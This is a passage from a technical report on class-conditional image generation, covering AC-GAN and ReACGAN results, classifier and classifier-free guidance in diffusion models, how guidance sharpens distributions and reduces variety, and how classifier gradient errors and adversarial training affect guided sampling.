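Rescaling the feature vectors and class vectors to length one removed most of the damage on Tiny-ImageNet without a second classifier or any other estimate of the entropy, so the missing entropy term can't be the main cause of that collapse. The table gives another reason to distrust the original baseline, because this AC-GAN scored 16.92 on CIFAR-100, while Gong and colleagues' scored 82.45 at the same weight. The implementations and evaluation procedures differ, but a gap this large suggests that Gong and colleagues' run had failed.

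The case for exploding gradients is weaker. Clipping the gradients is the most direct treatment, but it made both scores worse. Kang and colleagues speculate that clipping makes the updates inaccurate. Besides keeping gradients small, normalisation limits how far the generator can lower its classification loss by making easier images, which may account for part of the improvement. With both vectors at length one, every logit lies between −1 and 1, so with 200 classes a softmax classifier can't give any class more than about 3.6% confidence. Dividing the logits by 0.75, as Kang and colleagues did for ReACGAN on Tiny-ImageNet, raises the limit only to about 7%.

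ImageNet doesn't fit the account well either. It has the most classes, yet Kang and colleagues' AC-GAN reached an FID of 26.35 there, and adding normalisation alone worsened it to 36.40. Without that change, AC-GAN had an Inception Score of 62.99, well above the 43.97 of BigGAN, which uses a projection discriminator, but BigGAN had the better FID, at 16.36. A bias towards easy examples would produce this combination of a high Inception Score and a worse FID. But AC-GAN also covered the pooled real images about as well as BigGAN did (0.963 against 0.955 on a score that mostly reflects coverage) and fell short more on realism, which complicates this reading. However, a pooled score can't show whether the images appeared under the right classes.

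### What ReACGAN changes and what it leaves alone

ReACGAN, Kang and colleagues' repaired version, combines normalisation with a new classification loss. The loss compares each image's feature vector with the vector for its own class and with the features of images from other classes in the same training batch. Once an image is close enough to its class vector, moving it closer no longer lowers the loss, and neither does separating two images from different classes once they are far enough apart.

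At its usual settings, the first cut-off leaves most of the reward for ever easier examples in place. Similarity can't exceed 1, and the chosen cut-offs lay between 0.90 and 1. On Tiny-ImageNet the cut-off was exactly 1, so it had no effect until the match was perfect.

ReACGAN scored well on datasets of real photographs. In the main comparison, its FID on Tiny-ImageNet was 27.10, compared with 96.04 for AC-GAN and 32.03 for BigGAN. On CUB-200, ReACGAN scored 15.40, AC-GAN 60.73 and BigGAN 18.30. On ImageNet, ReACGAN scored 13.98 with 256 images per batch, though it and BigGAN had up to 600,000 training steps and AC-GAN only up to 200,000. Its advantage over BigGAN disappeared with batches of 2,048, where BigGAN scored 7.89 and ReACGAN 8.23. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, AC-GAN came within 0.6 points of ReACGAN.

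On ImageNet, ADC-GAN did better than ReACGAN with the smaller batches, scoring 11.65, and worse with the larger ones, scoring 9.46 after the same 200,000 steps. These rankings are uncertain because the researchers ran ADC-GAN only once at each batch size.

ReACGAN does not solve the entropy problem. Kang and colleagues tested their own model on Gong and colleagues' three overlapping normal distributions, and it failed in much the same way as AC-GAN. They attribute the failure to the same pressure to reduce conditional entropy. When they added TAC-GAN's second classifier, ReACGAN learned the distributions accurately. A GAN can therefore train stably without having a correct objective, and vice versa.

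On photographs, adding the second classifier made little difference. ReACGAN's FID went from 7.88 to 7.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 27.10 to 26.14 on Tiny-ImageNet. Kang and colleagues suggest that the classes in these curated datasets may hardly overlap, which would leave little for the entropy term to correct. But these FIDs pool the classes, so errors within a class might not show up in them. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* reports tests with hinge loss on CIFAR-100 in which ReACGAN's pooled FID was close to ADC-GAN's, at 12.52 against 10.73, while its FID within classes was 140.47 against 103.78.

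## Guidance strength in diffusion models: what happens when the classifier is given extra weight

A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise added, at varying strengths, to real images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of perhaps 250 steps. By the same reasoning as Alain and Bengio's result for denoising autoencoders, each prediction gives an estimate of ∇log p_t(x), where p_t is the density of real images with noise of level t added. The sampler therefore has an image prior for every noise level.

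Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added a classifier to each step:

1. The diffusion model computes a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image.
2. A classifier trained on noisy images computes g, the gradient of its log-confidence in the requested class.
3. The program moves the mean to μ + sΣg and draws the next image from a normal distribution around it.

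The update resembles PPGN's, but the added noise keeps its proper strength and s changes only the classifier's weight. When s = 1, sampling with perfect networks and very small steps would produce the target conditional distribution. When s is above 1, sampling aims for a sharpened distribution proportional to p(x) p(y|x)^s.

### Why the scale went above 1

Dhariwal and Nichol first raised the scale because the images they generated at scale 1 did not look like the requested class, even though the classifier gave that class a probability of around 50% for the finished images. They were guiding an unconditional model, which is trained without class labels. Larger scales produced recognisable images and raised the probability to nearly 100%.

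The images show that the probability of 50% was wrong. If both networks had been exact, they would have produced ordinary members of the class at scale 1, so the classifier, the diffusion model or both must have been inaccurate. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reproduced a similar failure in a small example, where guidance from a linear classifier at scale 1 left a sizeable share of the samples in the wrong class.

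Dhariwal and Nichol also guided a conditional model, which had learned p(x|y) from labelled images. Such a model already contains one factor of p(y|x), so guidance with scale 1 brings the total power to 2. Their results for 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet pictures are easier to compare with that total included:

| Diffusion model | Scale | Total power of p(y\|x) | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
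|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | None | 0 | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | None | 1 | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. Both are computed from the features of a pretrained network.

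The two rows with a total power of 1 have the same target distribution, but their FIDs are 33.03 and 10.94. The separate classifier probably causes most of that gap, since guidance at scale 1 was worse than no guidance.

In the conditional rows, precision and Inception Score keep improving as the scale rises from zero to 10, but recall falls by half. FID, which depends on both quality and variety, is best at the middle setting. In a finer sweep at 128 by 128 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol found that precision rose smoothly and recall fell as the scale increased above 1.

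Image quality can improve without a loss of variety. Adding a second diffusion model to enlarge small images improved FID from 10.94 to 7.49 and left recall at 0.63. Guidance lowered FID more, but it also lowered recall. At scale 1, the guided model still had a recall of 0.52, well above the 0.28 of BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN at the time.

### The sharpened distribution with exact numbers

The example of two normal distributions, with means of +1 and −1, shows what sharpening does when nothing is inaccurate. The calculations for this example are original to this report. The sharpened density for class + is proportional to

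exp(−(x − 1)²/2) × p(+|x)^(s−1)

and its peak is where the pull of the bell curve balances the push of the classifier:

x = 1 + 2(s − 1)/(1 + exp(2x))

| s | Peak | Standard deviation | Average confidence | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 6% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 2.45 | 0.54 | 0.99 | Almost none |

The peak moves slowly because the classifier's push weakens exponentially as x grows, while the bell curve's opposing pull gets stronger. Without the bell curve, a search would keep increasing x without limit.

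The hard examples disappear much faster than the most common output shifts. At s = 2, that output has shifted by only 0.17, but almost two thirds of the class members on the wrong side of the boundary are gone. Someone who looked at a few typical samples would see little difference.

### Guidance without a separate classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the separate classifier. They trained one network both with and without class labels by hiding the label at random, and hiding it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well. At each sampling step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the label and once without, and the sampler uses

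ε̃ = s ε(x,y) − (s − 1) ε(x)

where ε(x,y) is the prediction with the label and ε(x) the prediction without it. Ho and Salimans write w for s − 1. The formula exaggerates whatever the label changes about the prediction.

This difference still contains an implicit classifier. By Bayes' rule, log p(y|x) equals log p(x|y) − log p(x) plus a term that doesn't depend on the image. The gradient of log p(y|x) is therefore the difference between the conditional and unconditional gradients, which the two noise predictions estimate. If both predictions were exact, classifier-free guidance would be the same as guidance by a perfect classifier.

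Part of the motivation was a suspicion about the scores. Classifier guidance follows a classifier's gradient, as an adversarial attack does. Ho and Salimans asked whether it improved Inception Score and FID simply because it was adversarial against classifiers like the one behind those scores. Their own method improved the scores as well. These are the results for 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet images with 256 sampling steps:

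| s | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" concludes that a model can improve its FID and Inception scores without attacking a classifier. It also notes that the difference between the model's conditional and unconditional noise predictions is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier.

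This shows whether an attack is necessary, but it doesn't show that classifier guidance gained nothing by exploiting the classifier's errors. It also doesn't rule out the other explanation, because images that are easy to classify raise the Inception Score however the model produced them. An Inception Score of 421 is twice the 210.4 that Nguyen and colleagues measured for real photographs. The image sizes and software differed, but the gap suggests that the strongly guided images were easier to classify than real ones.

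Dropping the separate classifier removes its errors, but the implicit classifier can have errors of its own, and a large s multiplies them. Ho and Salimans cite earlier findings that classifiers derived from generative models usually do worse than ones trained to classify. Their strongly guided images also had saturated colours, which a preference for easy-to-classify images doesn't obviously explain.

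The bias towards easy examples remains because it comes from the power s. Ho and Salimans illustrated this bias with three normal distributions in two dimensions. As guidance grew stronger, each class moved away from the other two and concentrated in a smaller region.

The method nevertheless became standard because it improves image quality. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model for ImageNet, improved from an FID of 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at s = 1.5. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), people now use the same extrapolation well outside image diffusion.

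### Sharpening before or after the noise

Guided samplers do not actually draw from the sharpened distribution. To do that, a sampler would need the density of sharpened data with noise added. Guidance uses the density of ordinary data with noise added, and sharpens that instead. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives both. For a noisy image x_t that came from an unknown clean image x₀, the two factors are

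- sharpen, then add noise: average of p(y|x₀)^s
- add noise, then sharpen: (average of p(y|x₀))^s

where both averages run over the clean images that could have produced x_t.

Suppose the guidance strength s is 2, and a very noisy image is equally likely to have come from a clear husky or a clear wolf. The classifier's husky probability is 1 for the clear husky and 0 for the clear wolf. The average of the squares is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, but guidance uses the square of the average, which is 0.25. For a noisy image that can only have come from a clear husky, both values are 1. Guidance therefore undervalues images that are ambiguous because of the noise, even if they could become clear huskies. It pushes the sample towards images that already look like huskies under heavy noise, and these tend to be the ones least like wolves.

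The two factors agree at s = 1, so ordinary conditional sampling doesn't have this problem.

### How far guided samples travel

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, analysed guidance for the same two normal distributions. They used a deterministic sampler, in which all the randomness is in the starting noise. Let a be the factor by which the signal has been scaled down, so that a rises from almost 0 in pure noise to 1 in the finished sample. For this example, their sampling equation simplifies to

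dx/da = 1 + 2(s − 1)/(1 + exp(2ax))

with x starting from a standard normal distribution. At s = 1, every sample moves up by exactly 1, which gives the correct distribution. For larger s, the second term resembles the classifier's push in the equation for the peak, but the exponent now contains a. While a is close to zero, the push doesn't fade however far x has already moved.

The equation keeps samples in order, so the median output can be found by starting at x = 0:

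| s | Median of class + after exact sharpening | Median of the guided sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 2.57 | About 10 |

At s = 10, half of the guided samples lie beyond 3.56, where only about 0.5% of the real class lies. At s = 100, the typical sample is near x = 10, where real members of the class almost never occur. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, for large enough s, almost all samples lie at a distance that grows in proportion to √(s − 1). They don't say how large s must be, but at s = 2 the median guided sample is already well beyond the median of the sharpened distribution.

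In the other, more surprising example, the two classes occupy separate intervals, so a perfect classifier gives every real member a confidence of 1. Raising 1 to any power leaves it unchanged, so the sharpened distribution is identical to the real class. Yet the guided samples cluster towards the end of the interval farthest from the other class. This happens because guidance acts on noisy versions of the samples, and the classes overlap once enough noise has been added.

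So guidance, unlike AC-GAN's classification loss with a perfect classifier, can reduce variety even when no real image is hard to classify.

### Different samplers, different distributions

The output also depends on the sampler. The two standard ones are DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which is deterministic. Without guidance and with small enough steps, they produce the same distribution. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) found a case in which they produce different distributions under guidance, and solved it exactly. In their example, the data as a whole follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and the requested class has mean 0 and variance 1.

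| Distribution | Variance | At s = 2 | At s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened | 2/(s + 1) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Guided DDPM | (2 − 2^(2−2s))/(2s − 1) | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Guided DDIM | 2^(1−s) | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Both samplers lose more variety than sharpening alone would, and DDIM loses it exponentially. According to the paper's text, guided DDPM has about twice the sharpened variance for large s, but the paper's formulas give about half. Bradley and Nakkiran say the two samplers seem to behave similarly on real images. In a test with three overlapping classes, their behavior became more similar as the overlap grew.

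They also worked out what guided DDPM does in the limit of small steps. Each step is equivalent to a pair of moves:

- The predictor takes an ordinary DDIM step for the class, without guidance.
- The corrector takes one Langevin step towards the sharpened distribution at the current noise level, with a power of 2s − 1.

At s = 2, the corrector's target is therefore a power of 3. A single Langevin step doesn't fully reach that target, so the result depends on how many steps the sampler takes at each level. When Bradley and Nakkiran increased the number of steps in Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, the images looked more strongly guided.

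*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the finding to models that hide and restore symbols instead of adding continuous noise. In its worked example, guided samples deviated from the sharpened distribution at every positive guidance strength, although weak guidance had only a small effect.

Most of these proofs cover one-dimensional distributions and exact predictions. They show that guidance does not sample from the sharpened distribution, but they don't determine how much variety a particular photograph model loses at s = 5.

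### When strong guidance leaves the data altogether

Both quality and variety usually get worse when s is too large. In the example with separate intervals, Chidambaram and colleagues found that strongly guided samples first overshoot the real data and return only near the end of sampling. In between, they pass through regions where the network had almost no training examples. The researchers constructed a case where a small average error in those regions is enough to stop the samples from returning. A large enough s made this happen with high probability, however small the permitted error.

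The same overshoot occurred on handwritten digits, and the images looked best at the largest scale without it (s = 4 in this notation). The overshoot did not appear on ImageNet, possibly because its classes are less cleanly separated. The experiments there measured how far pixel values strayed outside the valid range. For tigers, s = 5 was the largest scale tested without such errors, and it seemed to give the best images. Peacocks were similar, but killer whales and porcupines already had errors at that scale, and choosing the largest scale without errors was of little use for basketballs. A single setting for all classes will therefore be too strong for some.

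### Why moderate guidance still helps

Exact conditional sampling needs only s = 1, yet users get better images at higher values. Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two possible reasons. People may prefer the images that guidance tends to produce, such as a single subject without clutter, to a faithful sample of the training data. Guidance may also hide the network's errors by keeping samples away from regions where its predictions are poor.

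In a constructed example of the second effect, a small network learned the gradient accurately near a large cluster of data and poorly elsewhere. Without guidance, its samples differed visibly from those of an exact model. With guidance at s = 3, the samples from both models concentrated on the large cluster, the rare examples disappeared, and the difference between the models shrank.

The FID results partly support this explanation. If the network were exact, FID should be best without guidance, because the unguided samples would match the distribution of real images. In Ho and Salimans' results, FID improved from 7.27 to 2.43 as s rose to 1.3, so a little guidance must have corrected more error than it introduced, as measured by FID. But this FID was computed over all classes together, so it could hide losses within a class.

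### Ways to keep more of the class

One remedy is to guide only at some noise levels. Bradley and Nakkiran cite a 2024 paper in which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reported that limiting guidance to an interval of noise levels improved quality and matched the data better. The two-class example shows why this can work, since most of the excess push comes early in sampling. If a sampler with s = 10 uses no guidance until noise accounts for less than three quarters of the variance within the class, the median output is 2.06 instead of 3.56, much closer to the sharpened median of 1.78.

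Another remedy is to have the sampler extrapolate away from the predictions of a worse version of the same model, as Karras and colleagues did. If both versions receive the same label, the difference between their predictions no longer contains an implicit classifier. It mainly reflects what the better model has learned and the worse one hasn't, so it can correct errors without systematically favouring images far from other classes. How well this works depends on whether the worse model makes the same kinds of error as the better one, only larger.

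Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, let the target change during sampling. At each step, a classifier finds the most probable class for the current noisy image, and guidance pushes towards that one. The aim was to avoid blends of incompatible images, such as a hand with two thumbs. The table gives the reduction in such errors relative to unguided sampling:

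| Images | Fixed classifier guidance | Dynamic Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of shape per image | 11% | 74% |
| At most one of each shape | −2% | 73% |
| Human hands | 18% (± 18) | 45% (± 5) |

At its best setting, Dynamic Guidance had a precision 8 points higher than fixed guidance on ImageNet, without a significant loss of recall. However, it gives the user less control, because the image ends up in whichever class it was already approaching. This would be a problem for someone who asked for a husky and got a wolf, but not for someone who asked for a hand and didn't mind which way the palm faced.

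Several recent methods choose better starting noise instead of changing the guidance. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) adjusts a batch of starting points together so that the model's first rough predictions, which already show the layout and main colours, differ as much as possible. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) tested a related method, DivIn, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Recall fell as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5, but it was higher with DivIn than with the standard sampler throughout that range. Spreading out the starting points adds variety, but it doesn't make each kind of image appear as often as it does in the real class.

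Other work changes how the samples are steered. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) adds a control that sends samples towards rarer images. Turning it up on ImageNet raised recall but worsened FID, so the user still has to choose between them. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) considers whether higher accuracy comes from easy-to-classify images. On CIFAR-10, classifier guidance produced the requested class 86.0% of the time, with an FID of 41.9 and a recall of 0.430. The paper's method, NA-RFM, did better on all three, though only slightly on recall. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't always reduce coverage, at least with ten well-separated classes.

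A last group of methods tries to sample the sharpened distribution correctly. Some run many samples at once and repeatedly copy or discard them to correct their proportions, while others take more Langevin steps at each noise level. Both need extra computation, and Chidambaram and colleagues note that exact sampling of this kind is computationally hard in the worst case. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, found an exact shortcut for data made of values of −1 and 1. If the logarithm of the extra weight is a linear function of the data, feeding a shifted and rescaled input to the ordinary denoiser gives the right answer with no guidance term. The network needs additional training on rescaled data because its original training doesn't cover such inputs.

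Correct sampling would remove the overshoot but not the bias towards easy examples. In the two-class example at s = 10, it would bring the median down from 3.56 to 1.78, while the real class has a median of 1. Reducing the median to 1 requires a lower s, which is practical only if the model makes good images without much guidance. Ho and Salimans warned that the lost variety matters most where part of the data is already underrepresented. A user who needs those cases may have to accept some worse images.

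## Errors in the guiding classifier, and robust classifiers as a remedy

Guidance by a separate classifier uses the slope of the classifier's log-confidence. The calculations for the sharpened distribution assumed that this slope was correct. In practice, the classifier is a network trained to output the right labels, and neither its training nor its test score measures how its output changes when the image changes slightly.

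### Right answers with wrong slopes

In the example with two normal distributions, the perfect classifier has a logit of 2x. Suppose a trained network computes 2x + 0.1 sin(100x) instead. The added term changes the confidence by at most 2.5 percentage points and the predicted class for fewer than 1 in 200 points, so an accuracy test would barely detect it. But the slope of the logit is now 2 + 10 cos(100x), which ranges from −8 to 12. The slope is negative over about 44% of the line, where guidance would push a sample away from class +.

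*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes a more drastic case. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can turn the gradient of a single logit into almost anything. This matters for searches that maximise a logit, as Simonyan and colleagues' did, but not for guidance, because the added function cancels out of the log-confidence. However, Srinivas and Fleuret also constructed a case in which the gradient of the loss changes greatly while the loss itself does not, which does apply to guidance.

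Since gradients can be this arbitrary, it is surprising that those of ordinary classifiers are often informative. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits happen to contain a rough model of p(x|y). To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with an extra term that pulled the logits' gradients towards those of the real density. The gradients became more structured and more useful for explaining the network's decisions, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

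### How much the diffusion prior can absorb

A diffusion model limits the damage from a bad gradient, because each step also moves the image towards realistic ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, use a standard result, Girsanov's theorem, to measure how far guidance diverts a sampler. For two samplers that differ only in their classifier's gradient, the theorem implies that the distributions of finished images satisfy

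KL divergence ≤ (s²/2) × average of ∫ n(t)² ‖e‖² dt

where e is the error in the faulty classifier's gradient, n(t) is the strength of the noise at time t and s is the guidance scale. If the errors stay the same size, doubling the scale quadruples the bound. The average runs over the images that the faulty sampler actually visits, so small errors on real photographs offer little reassurance if guidance leads somewhere else.

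The timing of an error also matters, because later denoising steps may remove a faint pattern that guidance adds early, but a pattern added in the last few steps is likely to remain. People who want to fool a classifier can use this. DPAC, a method for making realistic images that a classifier mislabels, applies guidance only late, for example in the last 20% of steps, because early guidance diverts the image more. A diffusion prior can therefore keep an image looking realistic without ensuring that it belongs to the class the classifier assigns.

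### Classifiers trained only on clean images

Dhariwal and Nichol trained their guiding classifier on noisy images, which requires a new classifier whenever the noise schedule or the set of classes changes. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied guidance by classifiers that lack this training. "Non-robust" in their title means trained without noise, rather than vulnerable to worst-case changes. They trained two copies of a small network to recognise female faces in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, one on clean images and the other on noisy ones.

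The accuracy of the classifier trained on clean images fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noising steps. Its gradients also changed abruptly between neighbouring noise levels, so successive corrections could point in very different directions. Guidance with these raw gradients disrupted sampling so badly that it produced no images.

The first fix is to classify a prediction of the finished image instead of the noisy image. The diffusion model already estimates the noise, so subtracting that estimate and rescaling gives a rough clean image. The classifier was accurate again on these predictions, and its gradients became steadier, though not as steady as those of the noise-trained copy. This method uses more memory because the program has to backpropagate through the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

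The second repair is a moving average of the gradients:

new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × current gradient

Averaging eventually lets a constant direction through at full strength, while fluctuations that are independent from step to step shrink to about 7% of their size. The average starts at zero and reaches only 63% of full strength after 100 steps, so guidance is weak at the start, as Vaeth and colleagues intended, because the predictions are least reliable then. But averaging can only remove errors that change direction, so a classifier that wrongly favours the same texture at every step will still add that texture.

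With both repairs, the clean-trained classifier did slightly better than the noise-trained one on CelebA. Images generated with its guidance had an FID of 13.9 against real female faces, the best of all the settings tested. On a synthetic set of sports balls, guidance towards baseballs raised the share of images labelled "baseball" from 29.6% to 91.1% and lowered the FID against real baseball images from 155.2 to 18.5.

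The classifier that guided the images also labelled them, so we can't tell from the 91.1% whether guidance exploited its errors. The drop in FID is better evidence, since adding faint patterns to pictures of the wrong ball would probably not cause it. The results on larger faces are harder to judge. The classifier labelled more than 99% of the images "female", but Vaeth and colleagues report that guidance altered male faces only slightly, towards what the classifier treats as female features, so some of those labels may be mistakes that guidance exploited.

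### Off-the-shelf classifiers and the choice of prediction target

Training-free guidance combines a pretrained diffusion model with any pretrained network, without training either further. It usually takes the classifier's gradient on the predicted clean image. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, cite a 2024 finding by Shen and colleagues that such guidance is more susceptible to adversarial gradients than guidance by a noise-trained classifier. A gradient is adversarial here if following it moves the image away from real improvement.

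Lee and Lee argue that the danger depends on what the diffusion network predicts. Let z = tx + (1 − t)ε be the noisy image, where x is the clean image, ε is the noise, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image).

| The network predicts | Estimate of the clean image | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The noise, ε | (z − (1 − t) × prediction) / t | Prediction error × (1 − t)/t |
| The velocity, x − ε | z + (1 − t) × prediction | Prediction error × (1 − t) |
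| The clean image, x | The prediction itself | Prediction error |

At t = 0.01, an error in the predicted noise becomes 99 times as large in the estimated clean image. These formulas are correct, but they don't show that predicting the clean image is best. If the prediction errors were equal, predicting velocity would give the smallest error in the estimate. Because z is known, the best possible noise prediction has an error exactly t/(1 − t) times that of the best clean-image prediction. This cancels the amplification, so ideal networks of all three kinds give the same estimate.

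The amplification therefore hurts only if a real network's noise error does not shrink as t approaches zero, which Lee and Lee say earlier experiments suggest. To rank clean-image prediction above velocity prediction, they also need the clean-image error to be much smaller in the first place. They argue that it is, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, while noise varies independently in every pixel value.

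They tested the ranking on points near two crossed lines, placed in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. The networks differed only in what they predicted. The table gives the percentage of guided samples that landed close to the lines:

| Dimensions | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.8 | 76.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| Velocity | 96.2 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |
| Clean image | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 72.4 | 93.3 |

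The order matches the theory in every column. But clean-image prediction dropped to 72.4% at 128 dimensions and then recovered. The theory doesn't predict this dip, which may be due to using only one random seed. The researchers set the cut-off distance so that 95% of the real data would pass. A score of 100% therefore means the samples varied less around the lines than the real points do, so it doesn't indicate perfect sampling.

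The larger experiment generated 143 bird species with pretrained models. One classifier guided the images and a separate one checked them. Lee and Lee measured the FID between the generated birds and photographs of real birds:

| Model | Predicts | Unguided | Best | Strongest guidance tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Noise | 42.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Velocity | 41.6 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
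| PixelFlow | Velocity | 44.1 | 36.2 | 47.7 |
| JiT-B | Clean image | 46.4 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| JiT-H | Clean image | 41.0 | 30.6 | 31.4 |

The clean-image models reached the best scores, and JiT-B did so with about a fifth of DiT's parameters. The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Lee and Lee write that JiT-H kept improving, but its score worsened at the strongest guidance setting. DiT, which should have been the most fragile, was still improving at its strongest setting, while PixelFlow got much worse. However, guidance strengths are not comparable across models, and DiT's fit to ImageNet as a whole did get worse.

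Recall, which measures coverage of the real images, doesn't follow the ranking either. It reached 0.59 for JiT-H and 0.49 for DiT, but only 0.37 for JiT-B. The models also differ in size and architecture, and some work on pixels while others work on compressed images. The crossed lines are good evidence that the prediction target can matter, but the bird results don't show that it matters more than these other differences.

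### Filtering the gradient

An image that fools the classifier is useless for some purposes, such as visual counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest meaningful change to an image that would make a classifier assign it to another class. An imperceptible pattern can also change the label, but it doesn't explain anything to a person.

Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025), in *DocVCE*, generate such explanations for scanned documents with a diffusion model. They noticed in early experiments that direct guidance tended to produce adversarial examples, so they adopted a filter that Farid and colleagues had proposed:

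1. Compute the gradient of the classifier that needs explaining.
2. Compute the gradient of the diffusion model's implicit classifier, as in classifier-free guidance.
3. Compare the directions of the two gradients in each patch of the image.
4. Set the first gradient to zero in every patch where the angle between them exceeds a limit.

What remains is consistent with two models that learned in different ways. An earlier method by Augustin and colleagues used a classifier that resists small worst-case changes as the second model, and projected one model's gradient onto a cone around the other's. Both methods fail where the two models make the same error.

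A filter can also remove too much. If a classifier recognises invoices by a mark that one scanner leaves on the page, an accurate explanation of the classifier should show that mark. But the implicit classifier may give the mark no weight, in which case the filter removes it and hides the flaw. Removing the mark does help someone who only wants a picture of an invoice.

DPAC instead filters the classifier's gradient for realism, removing the part parallel to ∇log p(x) because that part directly changes how probable the image is. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, strong guidance gave an FID of 69.37 with raw gradients and 44.89 after filtering. At each method's best setting, the gap was small (34.66 with raw gradients and 33.90 with DPAC), although DPAC needed only a third of the guidance strength.

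Lee and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that an ideal version would leave the distribution of images unchanged, but this can't be the full explanation. How often a classifier reports the target class depends only on the distribution of images, so guidance that changes this rate must also change the distribution. The practical filter is an approximation, and it evidently does less visible damage. The images are still meant to fool the classifier, so keeping them realistic in this way does not ensure that they show the target class.

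### Adversarial training

Instead of correcting gradients during sampling, one can train the classifier so that its gradients are better. Adversarial training does this by solving a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(C_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, and δ is a change to the image x, of size at most r. For each batch of labelled images, the program takes a few gradient steps to find the change that raises the loss most, shrinking δ whenever it exceeds r. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

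To see what this does to the gradient, suppose huskies and wolves differ in eye colour and in a faint pattern spread over 10,000 pixels. Eye colour averages +1 in huskies and −1 in wolves. Each pixel of the pattern averages 0.02 in one direction for huskies and 0.02 in the opposite direction for wolves. All of these values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy when every value may change by 0.05 |
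|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 98.7% | About 1% |
| Best robust classifier | 84% | 83% |

The ordinary classifier relies heavily on the pattern, whose pixels are very informative when taken together. But a shift of 0.05 is enough to reverse each of these pixels, and shifting them all by that amount makes the classifier almost certain that a typical wolf is a "husky", even though the eyes are the same. The pattern is therefore a useful but non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The robust classifier gives the pattern no weight, so a search that follows its gradient changes only the eyes and can raise the confidence only by changing something a person can see.

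Real networks behave similarly. Srinivas and Fleuret cite several studies, including one by Santurkar and colleagues from 2019, which found that activation maximisation gives images closer to what people perceive when the network is adversarially trained. Srinivas and Fleuret note that those studies left the reason unclear, and conjecture that their own extra training term, which fits the density implied by the logits to the data, may have similar effects to adversarial training. They leave the proof to future work. Kawar, Ganz and Elad brought adversarially trained classifiers to diffusion models in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*.

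In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) tested what adversarial training contributes. Their generator is a flow model, which turns noise into an image by following a learned velocity. They ran the model backwards from real photographs to find the intermediate states that lead to real images. They then trained a classifier to distinguish those states from the ones the generator normally passes through, and used its gradient to move new samples towards the states found from photographs.

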